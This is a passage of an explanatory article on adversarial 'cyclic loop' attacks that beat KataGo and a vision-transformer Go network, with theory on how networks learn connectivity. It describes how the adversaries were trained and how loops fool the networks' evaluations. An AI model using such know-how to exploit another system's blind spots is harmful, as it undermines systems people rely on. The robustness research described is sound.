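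The attack on the May 2023 network made it look a little as if training had pushed the problem somewhere else, since the loop moved from the corner to the side. The larger loop of 2024 fits that explanation less well, because it also worked against older networks. It beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits, more often than the adversary trained specifically for that network. The weakness therefore existed before Wu's repair of early 2024, though nobody had found it.

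The nine rounds of iterated training are closer to the situation in the argument, and each victim could still beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. However, the training set-up made forgetting unlikely. KataGo-style training draws on a window of recent games, and the victims' window was large enough to hold every game from the earlier rounds, so each victim was still training on the old defences while it learned the new one. Tseng and colleagues say this was unintentional and probably helped. Wu's retraining of KataGo also added new positions to the existing ones instead of replacing them.

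A fair test of forgetting would remove the old games from training and then repeat the old attacks. Even if the defences disappeared, that wouldn't prove a limit on what the network can represent, because neural networks can lose skills they are no longer trained on even when they could have kept them.

The retained defences are evidence against a strict version of the limit, in which no setting of the weights could handle these loops. If that were true, training on them would not have helped so much, and the May 2023 network could hardly have won 94% of its games against the original adversary without search. The results so far can't exclude a weaker version, in which the network can memorise the shapes that each adversary tends to create but can't represent what they have in common.

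Gleave and colleagues had also trained networks with larger convolutional filters, so that each layer covered more of the board, and saw no improvement on loops. But they used old KataGo games, which contained hardly any loops, so a lack of examples could explain the result at least as well as a problem with convolution. They thought a network with a different design, trained on its own games, would give a clearer answer, and Tseng and colleagues later built one with a vision transformer.

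### Poor generalisation or too many cases

Tseng and colleagues conclude from the repeated attacks that the networks don't generalise well from one kind of loop to another. A person who understood one of the nine adversaries' strategies would almost certainly know how to beat the others, but the networks had to train against each one separately.

Wu puts more weight on how many kinds of loop there are. The loop may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and any eye may or may not be of the two-headed-dragon type. The stones may connect solidly or loosely. The group inside may be dead, alive or unsettled. The loop may be racing to capture another group, trying to make eyes, or both. There may also be ko fights, liberties that the opponent can't fill without preparation, and loops inside loops. If each of these last three is either present or absent, the features give 720 combinations. If three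 groups are involved and each can have 3 to 10 liberties, the number rises to about 370,000, before considering the loop's size or position on the board.

An adversary can win with just one combination, and once it does, training does little to push it toward others. Wu therefore advises against reading much into the particular version any one adversary finds. The nine rounds probably covered a small part of this variety, even though the victims played many games against loops. KataGo's training covered more kinds of loop, but in far fewer games.

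Variety can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary capturing races also come in an enormous number of combinations, and KataGo evaluates most of them well without having seen each one in training. Variety causes so much trouble with loops because, as Wu agrees, what KataGo learns from ordinary races doesn't carry over well enough to them.

If the problem were mainly a shortage of examples, each new attack should take more compute as training covers more cases. The evidence is mixed. After about 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games against the final victim at 256 visits. The original adversary had needed more compute than that to learn to beat the unprotected 2022 network. The same victim was much harder for the atari adversary to beat when it searched more deeply. The compute needed to attack KataGo itself didn't rise steadily, but most of those attacks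 built on earlier adversaries, so their compute figures don't reliably measure how hard each attack was to develop.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a complete defence. Their main obstacle was the compute needed to find new attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the victims. They suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less compute, or training with a varied population of opponents instead of a single program playing itself. Someone replying to lightvector on the Go forum relayed a simpler idea, to train KataGo on toroidal Go as well, where the edges of the board join up and loops are common in normal play.

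Researchers can count a network's errors exactly in small games with known answers, but nobody can compile a complete list of the loops that KataGo still gets wrong in Go. In the 2026 Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some rare combination of a large enough loop and the wrong surrounding details will defeat the network.

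Wu contrasted this with how people learn. A person can often grasp the idea after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation. The comparison isn't quite even, because a person usually also gets an explanation, while KataGo's training provides only positions, moves and results. But Tseng and colleagues' victim networks played thousands of games in which a loop decided the result without learning a defence that worked against the next adversary.

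## Replacing convolution with a vision transformer, 2024

Every network in these attacks was convolutional, so retraining them could not show whether convolution was to blame. In the 2023 discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers behind the cyclic attack asked whether the weakness came from convolution or from AlphaZero-style training. A commenter replied, "Why not both?" Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer and keeping the training method the same.

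*Beyond the Board* explains that a transformer might have less trouble with large loops than a convolutional network because it processes the whole board at once. Results from image recognition were less encouraging. Some researchers had found vision transformers modestly harder to fool than convolutional networks, but others disputed this.

### The transformer and its training

Transformers had played Go before. *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) trained transformer-based and residual networks on the same million games that KataGo had played against itself. This fairly compares how well the two designs predict KataGo's moves, but it is a poor test of how they handle loops, because both also learn from games in which neither side exploited KataGo's misjudgements. Tseng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks only on games that transformers had played.

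A transformer works on a list of tokens, each a set of numbers describing one piece of the input. Tseng and colleagues started from KataGo's usual inputs, which are 22 yes-or-no facts about each point and 19 numbers about the whole game, such as its rules. They copied the 19 numbers to every point, which gave each point 41 numbers. They padded the board to 20×20 and cut it into 2×2 squares. This produced 100 tokens with 164 numbers each, and a learned step converted each token to 384 numbers.

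In each layer, attention compares every token with every other, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons instead of the 130,000 needed with one token per point. Each layer runs six sets of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model splits the tokens back into points, and KataGo's usual output layers compute the policy and value. The new network therefore has the same inputs and outputs as KataGo, but everything between them is different.

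Tseng and colleagues first trained a 4-layer transformer, because a small network plays games quickly. They then trained an 8-layer network on the smaller one's recent games before having it play its own, and repeated this with a 16-layer network. Self-play search rose from 600 to 2,000 visits per move. The final network has 29 million weights, compared with 47 million in the 2022 KataGo network.

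The whole run took an estimated 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of the compute behind that KataGo network. (The actual figure was 1,247, because the team used an unnecessarily slow number format. The estimate corrects for this.)

As a control, Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network from scratch with similar settings. It took only 121 GPU-days and was slightly stronger than the 8-layer transformer, which has five times as many weights. They concluded that vision transformers seem less suited to Go than convolution. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design, so that no longer looks like a general rule. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* credits the new design with significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed.

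### Playing strength

A weak network's failure on loops would mean little, so Tseng and colleagues measured the 16-layer transformer's strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every loss. In games against several KataGo networks, the transformer with 32,768 visits per move rated 1,125 points above the 2022 KataGo network without search. An earlier estimate had put that searchless network at 2,738 on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. Adding the two gives 3,863, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. At 65,536 visits the estimate rises to 3,974, which would be superhuman.

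KataGo's December 2023 network reached about the same level, 3,951, with 64 visits. The transformer therefore needed roughly a thousand times as much search to play equally well.

Because these estimates compare the transformer with humans only indirectly, the team also tested it against people. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly against humans and usually giving them a handicap, and peaked at ninth place. Strong professionals rarely play there, so Tseng and colleagues paid two of them for games. The transformer beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It lost its first game against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, and won the second by 4 points. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes all three games.

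Li won the first game with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening, and agreed to avoid it in the rematch. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and its developers corrected it by adding positions from the sequence to the training games. KataGo now starts 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions, and the transformer's training included none of them. Both designs had this weakness, and different training data was enough to fix it in one of them. This shows that two designs can share a weakness that comes from neither, though it doesn't prove that the same is true of loops.

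### The attack on the transformer

The original cyclic adversary had trained only against convolutional networks. With no further training, it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to the 3.5% it won against ELF OpenGo. The transformer plays at a professional level with that much search, so the adversary, a beginner-level program, could hardly have won any games by ordinary means. In the sample games on the project website, the adversary wins by 86.5 to 130.5 points after capturing a loop of stones.

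Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer, and its win rate rose to 78% at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took an estimated 409 GPU-days, which is similar to some of the later attacks on KataGo but amounts to 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the adversary's earlier training, the attack used almost five times as much compute as training the transformer. The win rate shows that the weakness exists, but these figures don't show that finding it takes little compute compared with training the transformer.

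The new attack produces a crowded board. The adversary's stones lie low around the edges, and the transformer holds a huge centre, mostly filled by the loop and the stones surrounding it. In one game described on the website, the adversary claims the centre at move 17 and finishes a small group there by move 49. The transformer surrounds this group and completes the loop at move 248, while the adversary closes in from outside.

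At move 255 the transformer captures the group inside its loop, which is how a person would normally defend. The adversary then plays back into the empty space and builds another group there. By move 283 the loop is lost, and the adversary captures it at move 335.

Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer without computer help when it was playing at 65,536 visits. Pelrine built a square group for the transformer to surround, and gave the stones outside the loop many liberties so that the transformer would have to detect the danger early. Tseng and colleagues call this attack the easiest of those that Pelrine reproduced by hand.

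The most direct evidence about the network's judgement comes from a position the team built on an 11×11 board. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning over ten trials. When one stone was changed to break the loop, the transformer correctly favoured Black, giving White a 1.7% chance. With 2,048 visits, it also judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%. The test repeats David Wu's experiment of cutting the loop, this time on a network without convolution and with published numbers, but it covers only one position.

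The weakness appeared early in training and persisted as the transformer grew stronger. Each time the team switched to a larger network, which started from random weights, the adversaries' win rates fell. The win rates soon recovered, while the new network was still learning from the smaller one's games and had not yet played any of its own, so the weakness can't have originated in its own self-play. The new network may have picked up the misjudgement from the smaller network's results, or both networks may have tended to learn the same wrong rule.

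### What the result rules out

Tseng and colleagues write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that the inductive biases of convolutional networks cause the weakness. The experiment does show that a network can misjudge loops without convolution in its main layers. So neither a limit peculiar to small filters nor a behavior that only convolutional networks learn can explain every case.

But convolution could still contribute to KataGo's failure. Lung cancer also occurs in people who have never smoked, and this doesn't clear smoking.

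Wu's circulating count could also apply to the transformer. A transformer learns during training which tokens to attend to, so it could learn to attend mostly to neighbouring tokens and pass running totals along the stones, much as a convolutional network might. Nobody has reported checking whether the transformer does this.

The two designs might also fail for unrelated reasons. One commenter on *Beyond the Board* had earlier suspected convolution and accepted that this was probably wrong, but noticed that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. The commenter suggested that the original attack might still have been convolutional in some sense. Wu replied that both attacks use loops and gave the difference little weight.

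The game results support Wu on this point. The original adversary won some games against the transformer without being fine-tuned against it, and the adversary that was fine-tuned against the transformer also did very well against the convolutional control network. Both designs evidently have trouble with the same positions, although the calculations that go wrong could differ between them.

A bigger difficulty is that the transformer was much weaker than KataGo at equal search and had far less training. More training might have taught it to judge loops. Its vulnerability increased with its strength during the run, which suggests otherwise, but a run forty times as long could turn out differently. The convolutional control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so Tseng and colleagues think transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. With one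 training run of each kind, that difference could also be due to chance.

Sixteen layers may also be too few to trace a large loop. Tseng and colleagues answer that, if depth were the problem, the transformer should do better on small boards, where loops are shorter. But it still lost to the fine-tuned adversary on 13×13 boards, and the smallest board on which KataGo had lost was 12×12.

The geometry supports their answer. A ring with seven stones on a side, about the largest that fits comfortably on an 11×11 board, passes through only 12 of the transformer's tokens. Tokens on opposite sides are six steps apart along the ring, so sixteen layers could carry information between them even if each layer moved it by one token. Judging whether the ring is safe takes more steps than carrying information around it, and how many layers attention needs for larger shapes is partly a theoretical question.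 Still, a slightly deeper network seems unlikely to fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper one would.

The tokens may have made loops harder to judge. Each token combines four points, so it can contain part of a loop together with the enemy stones beside it, which the network then has to separate. The team tried 21 combinations of token size and other settings and chose among them by how quickly the networks learned from ordinary KataGo games. Loops rarely occur in those games, so a design that judges them well could have lost that comparison. *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* used a different kind of transformer, and a hybrid of convolution and attention in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* lost less often to the cyclic adversary, so the results for one vision transformer don't show how every network that uses attention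 would perform.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

With convolution excluded, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate, since two copies of one program may never challenge each other's way of judging groups. This is an argument by elimination. The experiment didn't test self-play, because every network in it trained that way. The networks also share other features, including a fixed number of layers. Elsewhere in the paper, Tseng and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the shared weakness comes from either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally. *Beyond the Board* also mentions the strategic dynamics of Go itself.

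In replying to the 2024 results, Wu again emphasizes how rare loops are in the training games. Unlike the self-play hypothesis, this explanation implies that replacing self-play with games between varied strong players would not help much, because endangered loops are also rare in professional games.

If shared habits are the problem, training against varied opponents should help, provided that some of them look for ways to exploit a loop. Tseng and colleagues suggest two existing methods that go beyond training a network against copies of itself. PSRO builds a collection of strategies and trains new ones against mixtures of the old. DeepNash, DeepMind's method for the board game Stratego, is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Training a convolutional Go network by either method would test the self-play hypothesis much more directly than changing the architecture did.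 A success would still need careful interpretation, because these methods would probably also put more loops into the training games.

### Training both designs on the same positions

The 2024 experiment changed the architecture and the training data together, because the transformer trained on games played by transformers and KataGo trained on its own games. Researchers would need to control the training data to separate these causes. It is also unclear how often endangered loops appeared in either set of games.

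A better comparison would train both designs on the same fixed positions, once with almost no loops and once with a small share of them added. The researchers would then test all four networks on new loops, including kinds absent from training, and on copies of those boards with the loop cut open. They should record each network's evaluation before any search and repeat the training several times from different random weights. The invented results below show how often each network misjudges new loops.

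| Training positions | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no loops | 90% | 88% |
| 1% loops | 40% | 15% |

In this example, both designs fail in the first row because of the missing data. Architecture matters in the second row because the transformer learns much more from the same examples. If both networks fell to 15% instead, convolution would make little difference. If both still failed on unfamiliar kinds of loop, they would probably share a learning bias. Errors on the training loops could mean that the networks are limited in what they can represent.

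Tseng and colleagues' experiment resembles only the first row, since nobody added loops to the transformer's training. A shortage of loops could make any design fail under those conditions, so the experiment doesn't test the part of Wu's 2023 explanation about whether convolution makes loops harder to learn when there are enough of them.

The added loops would need correct labels. *Vision Transformers for Computer Go* used KataGo's moves and estimates as labels, which is fine for ordinary positions but would teach both designs KataGo's mistakes about loops. Instead, a search could label positions close enough to the capture for it to resolve, or an exact solver could label small fights.

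The labels can also be used to test self-play, which may do harm both by making loops rare and by scoring the few that occur as safe. Training a third pair of networks on the same loops, but labelled with the results of the original self-play games, would show how much harm the wrong scores do when the number of loops stays the same.

KataGo's public training games would allow a rougher version with less computation. Games from before December 2022 contain very few loops, and later games include loops that its developers added. Tseng and colleagues have already trained a separate 16-layer transformer on KataGo's games, and it was about 277 Elo points stronger than the one they attacked. Training both designs on games from each period would fill in all four cells of the table, but the researchers would have to account for the later games coming from stronger networks.

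## What theory says about networks and connected shapes

Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper transformer would judge loops correctly. Theory can help answer part of that question, which is how many layers a network needs to work out which stones belong together. Researchers have studied a simpler version since the 1960s, in which a network must decide whether the black squares in a black-and-white grid form a single connected shape. A network that can't tell whether stones on a Go board are connected can't reliably count a group's liberties or eyes.

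### Minsky and Papert's theorem

The perceptron, an early neural network, has a single layer of detectors. Each detector examines some of the squares in a picture and outputs yes or no. The perceptron multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts the picture if the total is above a threshold. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) proved that if each detector is limited to a fixed number of squares, the perceptron misjudges whether some shapes are connected once the picture is large enough, however many detectors it has and whatever their weights. The theorem became the centrepiece of their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

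The proof is simplest when each detector covers only a small area. The four pictures below stand for much wider ones. In all four, the three long bars stay the same and only the short links at the two ends change.

```
A  X X X X X X X      B  X X X X X X X
   X . . . . . X         X . . . . . .
   X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
   . . . . . . .         . . . . . . X
   X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X

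C  X X X X X X X      D  X X X X X X X
   . . . . . . X         . . . . . . .
   X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
   X . . . . . .         X . . . . . X
   X X X X X X X         X X X X X X X
```

B and C are connected, while A and D are each in two pieces. Going from A to B changes only the right end, and so does going from C to D. No detector covers both ends, so the change adds the same amount to the total in both cases. The four totals therefore satisfy

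D = B + C − A

If the threshold is 10, B and C score 12, and A scores 9, then D scores 15 and the perceptron wrongly accepts it. Any other weights that get A, B and C right also get D wrong.

The full theorem allows each detector to cover any k squares, however far apart. To prove it, Minsky and Papert used a picture in which every other row is completely black and each row in between can contain any number of black squares. The shape is connected exactly when every in-between row contains at least one black square.

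Rearranging the black squares within an in-between row never changes the right answer. So if a perceptron solves the task, averaging its weights over all such rearrangements gives another perceptron that solves it. The new perceptron's total depends only on the numbers of black squares in the in-between rows, written x₁, x₂ and so on. Because each detector covers at most k squares, this total is a polynomial of degree at most k in these numbers.

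With two in-between rows, Minsky and Papert's trick sets x₁ = (t − 1)² and x₂ = (t − 3)² and lets t run from 0 to 4.

| t | x₁ | x₂ | Connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | Yes |

The total has to be above the threshold, then below it, above, below and above again. A polynomial in t needs a degree of at least 4 to do that. Each x is quadratic in t, so a degree of 4 in t requires k to be at least 2. With m in-between rows, the same argument shows that k must be at least m, so larger pictures need detectors that cover more squares.

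DeLiang Wang points out in *On Connectedness* that, despite the theorem, a perceptron could recognize connectedness in pictures of a fixed size by having one detector for every connected shape. However, the number of shapes grows exponentially with the size of the picture. The theorem covers only one layer of detectors. Minsky and Papert expected a second layer to help very little with connectedness, and according to Wang they still thought in 1988 that networks with several layers were no more powerful for this task. Later constructions showed that this was too pessimistic for networks with many layers.

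### Holes and local counting

Pictures A to D all contain 23 black squares and 22 pairs of squares that touch along a side. For shapes made of thin lines like these, the number of squares minus the number of touching pairs equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. A and D have two pieces and one hole, and B and C have one piece and no holes, so the difference is 1 in all four pictures.

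Minsky and Papert used a relation of this kind, which goes back to Euler, to show that small detectors can test certain combinations of pieces and holes even though they can't test for either alone. If the picture has no holes, the count gives the number of pieces. Doroudi notes in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities* that a perceptron can detect connectedness when the picture is guaranteed to have no holes, which surprised Minsky and Papert at first.

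So loops make connectedness hard for the simplest networks. Loops are also the problem in Wu's explanation of KataGo's failure, because running totals of liberties are correct on chains and branching groups but wrong on rings. KataGo is far more powerful than a perceptron, so this is an analogy and not a proof about KataGo. But it suggests why a network could do very well with local counts in ordinary games, where large loops hardly ever matter.

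### How far eighty convolutions reach

The 40-block KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has about 80 convolutions, enough for a signal to cross the board four times. Following a group stone by stone can take many more convolutions than crossing the board. If each step along the stones takes one or two convolutions, the network can follow a group for between 40 and 80 steps.

| Shape on a 19×19 board | Stones | Steps between the farthest two stones |
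|---|---|---|
| Square ring, nine stones on a side | 32 | 16 |
| Square ring along the edge of the board | 72 | 36 |
| Loop winding back and forth across the board | 200 | 100 |
| Open chain winding back and forth across the board | 199 | 198 |

KataGo has enough layers to trace any plain square ring, including the largest one that fits on the board. The cyclic adversary also wins on 12×12 boards, where a ring along the edge has only 44 stones and its farthest stones are 22 steps apart. KataGo therefore loses to loops that it has enough layers to trace. It doesn't have enough layers to trace the two winding shapes stone by stone, but such groups almost never occur in a game.

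To judge a group, a network has to reach every stone and also work out eyes, shared liberties and which side captures first. The same layers do all of this, so a large ring may leave few layers for the other tasks. But a program may not need to trace a loop to attack it. The cyclic adversary's network has only 6 blocks, or about 12 convolutions, which is too few to trace even the smallest ring in the table step by step, so it presumably relies on its search and on simpler cues.

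Tracing takes many steps but little memory. Minsky and Papert described a procedure that remembers only two positions at a time. It scans the picture in order, and when it meets an edge that might belong to a new piece, it walks along that edge. If it returns to its starting point without passing any square from earlier in the scan, it has found a separate piece. Minsky and Papert took this as a sign that connectedness is naturally a step-by-step task, and that a machine that does everything at once would need very large resources to compute it. A compromise between the two approaches needs only a handful of rounds.

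### Repeated doubling

The method treats the stones as a graph, meaning a set of nodes with links between some of them. Here each stone is a node, and two stones of the same colour have a link if they touch. Write R₀(a, b) if a and b are the same stone or touch each other. Each further round then applies one rule:

Rᵣ₊₁(a, b) holds if there is some stone c for which Rᵣ(a, c) and Rᵣ(c, b) both hold.

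In a row of nine stones, R₀ joins stones one step apart. The first round joins stones up to two steps apart, the second up to four, and the third up to eight, which covers the whole row. The winding chain of 199 stones takes eight rounds, because 2⁸ = 256 is the first power of two above 198. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the length, so doubling the length adds one round.

Loops don't cause errors when the network is working out which stones are connected. Going round a ring twice may reconfirm a known connection, which changes nothing, but counting a liberty twice would make a running total wrong. Once the network knows which stones form a group, it can go through the empty points and count each one that touches the group exactly once.

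Attention suits this method because any token can fetch information from any other. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, gave a complete design for a transformer that solves connectivity by repeated doubling. For a graph with n nodes, it uses 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers (the brackets mean rounding up), which is 36 layers for the 361 points of a Go board. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of a, b and c. On a Go board that would be 47 million tokens, compared with the 100 used by the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained.

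Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved a similar result that uses much less space. Their transformers identify the connected parts of a graph with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the longest distance within any part. In their proof, each layer acts as a round of messages between many computers with small memories, so the transformer can use an existing method for such computers. The proof doesn't give the constant in front of the logarithm, so we can't use it to calculate how many layers a Go board would need.

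Transformers can also learn the doubling method from examples. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of letters, where the network has to find where the current letter last appeared, move to the letter after it, and repeat this k times. A step-by-step method would need about k layers. In the trained networks, each added layer doubled the number of jumps they could manage, from up to 4 with four layers to 8 with five and 16 with six. Their attention patterns also closely matched the intermediate steps of the doubling method.

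Merrill and Sabharwal found the same advantage of depth on another task, tracking the combined effect of a long series of shuffles of five objects. Adding about five layers doubled the length of series a transformer could handle. Doubling the network's width (how many numbers it stores per token) added only about seven shuffles.

### Lower bounds and their assumptions

It is harder to prove that a transformer needs this many layers. Sanford and colleagues showed that, if the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture is true, the depth must grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. According to this conjecture, the same network of small computers needs a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. Every node has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so the two graphs look the same locally. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning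 Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) extends the bound, under the same conjecture, to a family of tasks equivalent to connectivity.

Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound rests on a different assumption. A transformer of fixed depth can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. Connectivity is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems solvable with that little memory are outside TC⁰. If they are right, connectivity is outside it too, and no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for graphs of every size. Both assumptions were unproved when these papers appeared.

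Even if both are true, neither sets a limit for a Go network, because they describe what happens as graphs grow without bound, and a Go board always has 361 points. The base-2 logarithm of 361 is about 8.5, and the 2024 Go transformer has 16 layers, although the unknown constants could still make 16 too few.

Sanford and colleagues' bound also assumes that each token stores far fewer numbers than the input contains. Otherwise a single token could collect the whole input, and the part of the network that processes tokens one at a time could compute the answer, because their model doesn't limit what that part can compute. The Go transformer stores 384 numbers per token, more than the number of points on the board, so the bound doesn't apply to it. A couple of layers still might not be enough, because the part that processes individual tokens is quite limited in a real network.

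Networks that can only send messages along a graph's links are a closer match for convolution. Sanford and colleagues cite a theorem about these networks that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network's depth times the square root of its width must be at least the fourth root of the number of links. A Go board has 684 links between neighbouring points, and the fourth root of 684 is about 5. KataGo's width is 256 numbers per point, and the square root of 256 is 16, so even a single layer would satisfy the bound, which matters only for very large graphs.

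### What trained networks learn instead

If networks of practical size can represent the right rule, the next question is whether training finds it. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, using a task that resembles looping groups. The network is given a picture of one closed curve and must mark each pixel that isn't on the curve as inside or outside.

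They first proved that small networks can tell whether a pixel is inside a closed curve. One method draws a line from the pixel to the border and counts how often it crosses the curve. An odd count means the pixel is inside. For a picture N pixels wide, a network can do this with log₂ N dilated convolutions of increasing spacing, followed by two simple layers. A board 19 points wide would need about five dilated layers. So a convolutional network doesn't have to trace a curve step by step either.

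Villalobos and colleagues then trained several designs on pictures of 42×42 pixels, with 95,000 training pictures for each family of curves. They tried several thousand networks per family. The best ones got almost every new picture completely right when its curve came from the training family, but they failed on other families. Training on two families at once didn't reliably help, and it made the dilated network worse on both. Many units inside that network responded to features of the particular curves, such as the gap at the centre of a spiral. The network had learned what the training curves looked like, but not a general way to tell inside from outside.

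This is a clear case of a learning bias. The networks could represent the right rule and had plenty of correctly labeled examples, but they still learned something narrower. KataGo's task is harder in one respect, because nobody labels its loops and it has to learn about them from game results.

Transformers can take similar shortcuts. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each possible link had an 8% chance of being present. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got almost none right on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, or of two separate clusters in which every node linked to every other. Adding layers and changing the training settings didn't help.

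The shortcut is to count each node's links. In a random graph, two nodes with many links are probably connected, because most well-linked nodes belong to the same large part of the graph. The rule fails when the graph is two separate clusters whose nodes all have many links, because two nodes in different clusters are not connected.

Ye and colleagues could explain when training produces the shortcut. They analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer combines three copies of what the network has computed so far, which triples its reach instead of doubling it. With L layers, it can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ, and they proved that a version with no negative weights can't go further. Two layers reach nine steps, exactly enough for a chain of ten nodes. By this formula, five layers would reach 243 steps, more than the winding chain of 199 stones requires.

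When a training graph contains connected nodes that are too far apart for the network to trace, the shortcut can often still give the right answer, so training strengthens it. When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs and retrained the ordinary two-layer transformer, it could then handle the separate chains as well. The training set could include a few graphs that were too hard without harm, but training only on easy ones hurt performance. A one-layer network that could trace three steps failed on nodes three steps apart if the connected nodes in its training graphs were never more than two steps apart.

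Graphs that are too hard probably do little harm to KataGo, because 40 blocks are enough to trace nearly all groups in real games. They could matter more for small networks such as the adversary's. KataGo is more like the one-layer network trained on easy graphs. Its ordinary games contain many short groups and small loops, and a rule that works for those may not extend to large loops, even when the network has enough layers.

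The kind of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a network can place a grid's nodes in a simple space and infer from their positions whether a path exists. A Go board is also a grid, but whether two stones are connected depends on the stones between them as well as their positions, so groups are more like the chains.

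Some evidence suggests that architecture affects actual play. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain. *From Images to Connections* (2023) compared convolutional networks with graph networks, which pass information along the links of a graph that the designers build from the position. After similar training, the graph networks did better in positions where distant parts of the board affect each other. The designers had given them the relevant connections in advance, much as KataGo is given the result of reading a ladder.

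### Repeating one layer

Most of the networks above have a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can take more steps to follow a longer shape without more weights. It also only has to learn the rule for following a shape once, rather than separately in every layer.

DeLiang Wang designed an early network that needed no training, a grid of connected units that switch on and off in a regular rhythm. Each unit pushes its neighbours in the same shape to switch on with it, and a central unit keeps different shapes out of step. Within a few cycles, all the units of a connected shape pulse together. Counting the pulses in one cycle gives the number of shapes, whatever their form.

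Villalobos and colleagues showed that a recurrent network can learn such a rule. Their theoretical solution starts at the border of the picture and repeatedly spreads the label "outside" to neighbouring pixels, stopping at the curve. One 3×3 convolution is enough if the network repeats it until nothing changes. But recurrent networks trained on full-size pictures also learned shortcuts, and got fewer than 40% of the pictures right in two of the three test families.

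Training on small pictures helped the networks generalize. They trained on curves of about 14×14 or 18×18 pixels, with few repetitions, and were then tested on the 42×42 pictures with more repetitions. They got at least 80% of the pictures completely right in every family, although none of those families had appeared in training. Villalobos and colleagues examined the intermediate steps and found that the networks had learned to spread the outside label and stop at the curve. Small pictures probably helped because the error signal had fewer repetitions to pass back through during training.

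Too many repetitions can also cause errors. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that repeats a single attention layer, using three repetitions on graphs made of eight separate four-node paths. They then tested it on two separate 16-node paths. It got every connection right with six repetitions, but it missed some with fewer, and with more it eventually treated nodes from different paths as connected.

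The false connections originate in training. Three repetitions don't quite finish spreading the information, and training reduces the resulting error by shifting the network's answers slightly towards treating all nodes as connected. A single shift does little harm, but each further repetition compounds it. Training with more repetitions makes the shift smaller, so the network can run for longer before it goes wrong. Wu's account of liberties counted twice describes a different cause, but in both cases extra steps add errors after the useful computation is finished.

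Results on mazes are also encouraging. The network in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) trained on 39×39 mazes and routes of up to 100 steps. It solved mazes of that size almost perfectly for routes of any length by starting again from wherever its last answer ended. It did less well on 99×99 mazes.

*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a network that updates every square until the whole maze settles. In mazes with one solution, it fills in dead ends until only the route remains. For harder mazes with many equally short routes, it first settles on something like a distance for each square. It solved 99.9% of the hard test mazes after less than 30 seconds of training on one GPU. Without the added layer that stores those distances, it solved none. Much of the solution is built into the design, which helps explain why it learned so quickly.

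Filling in dead ends has a counterpart in Go. If a program repeatedly removed every stone with fewer than two neighbours in its group, a thin chain or branching group would disappear, while a ring would remain. A network could therefore detect a large loop with a simple local rule if it could repeat the rule enough times. Deciding whether the loop is safe would still require knowledge of eyes and capturing races, which none of the maze or curve experiments test.

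At least one study has used AlphaZero's training method on a recurrent network, though for a different kind of game. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Palma, Santos and Dias (2025) trained a recurrent convolutional network on small maps, then had it play on larger ones with more repetitions. They report promising results after little training, including on terrain and tactical situations that differed from those in training. But those games depend more on moving units and winning battles than on tracing connected shapes, so the results are only weak evidence about how such a network would handle loops. A closer test for Go would be to train a recurrent network on small boards with many loops, then check how it evaluates larger loops on a full board.

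## Games with known answers: what size and training remove
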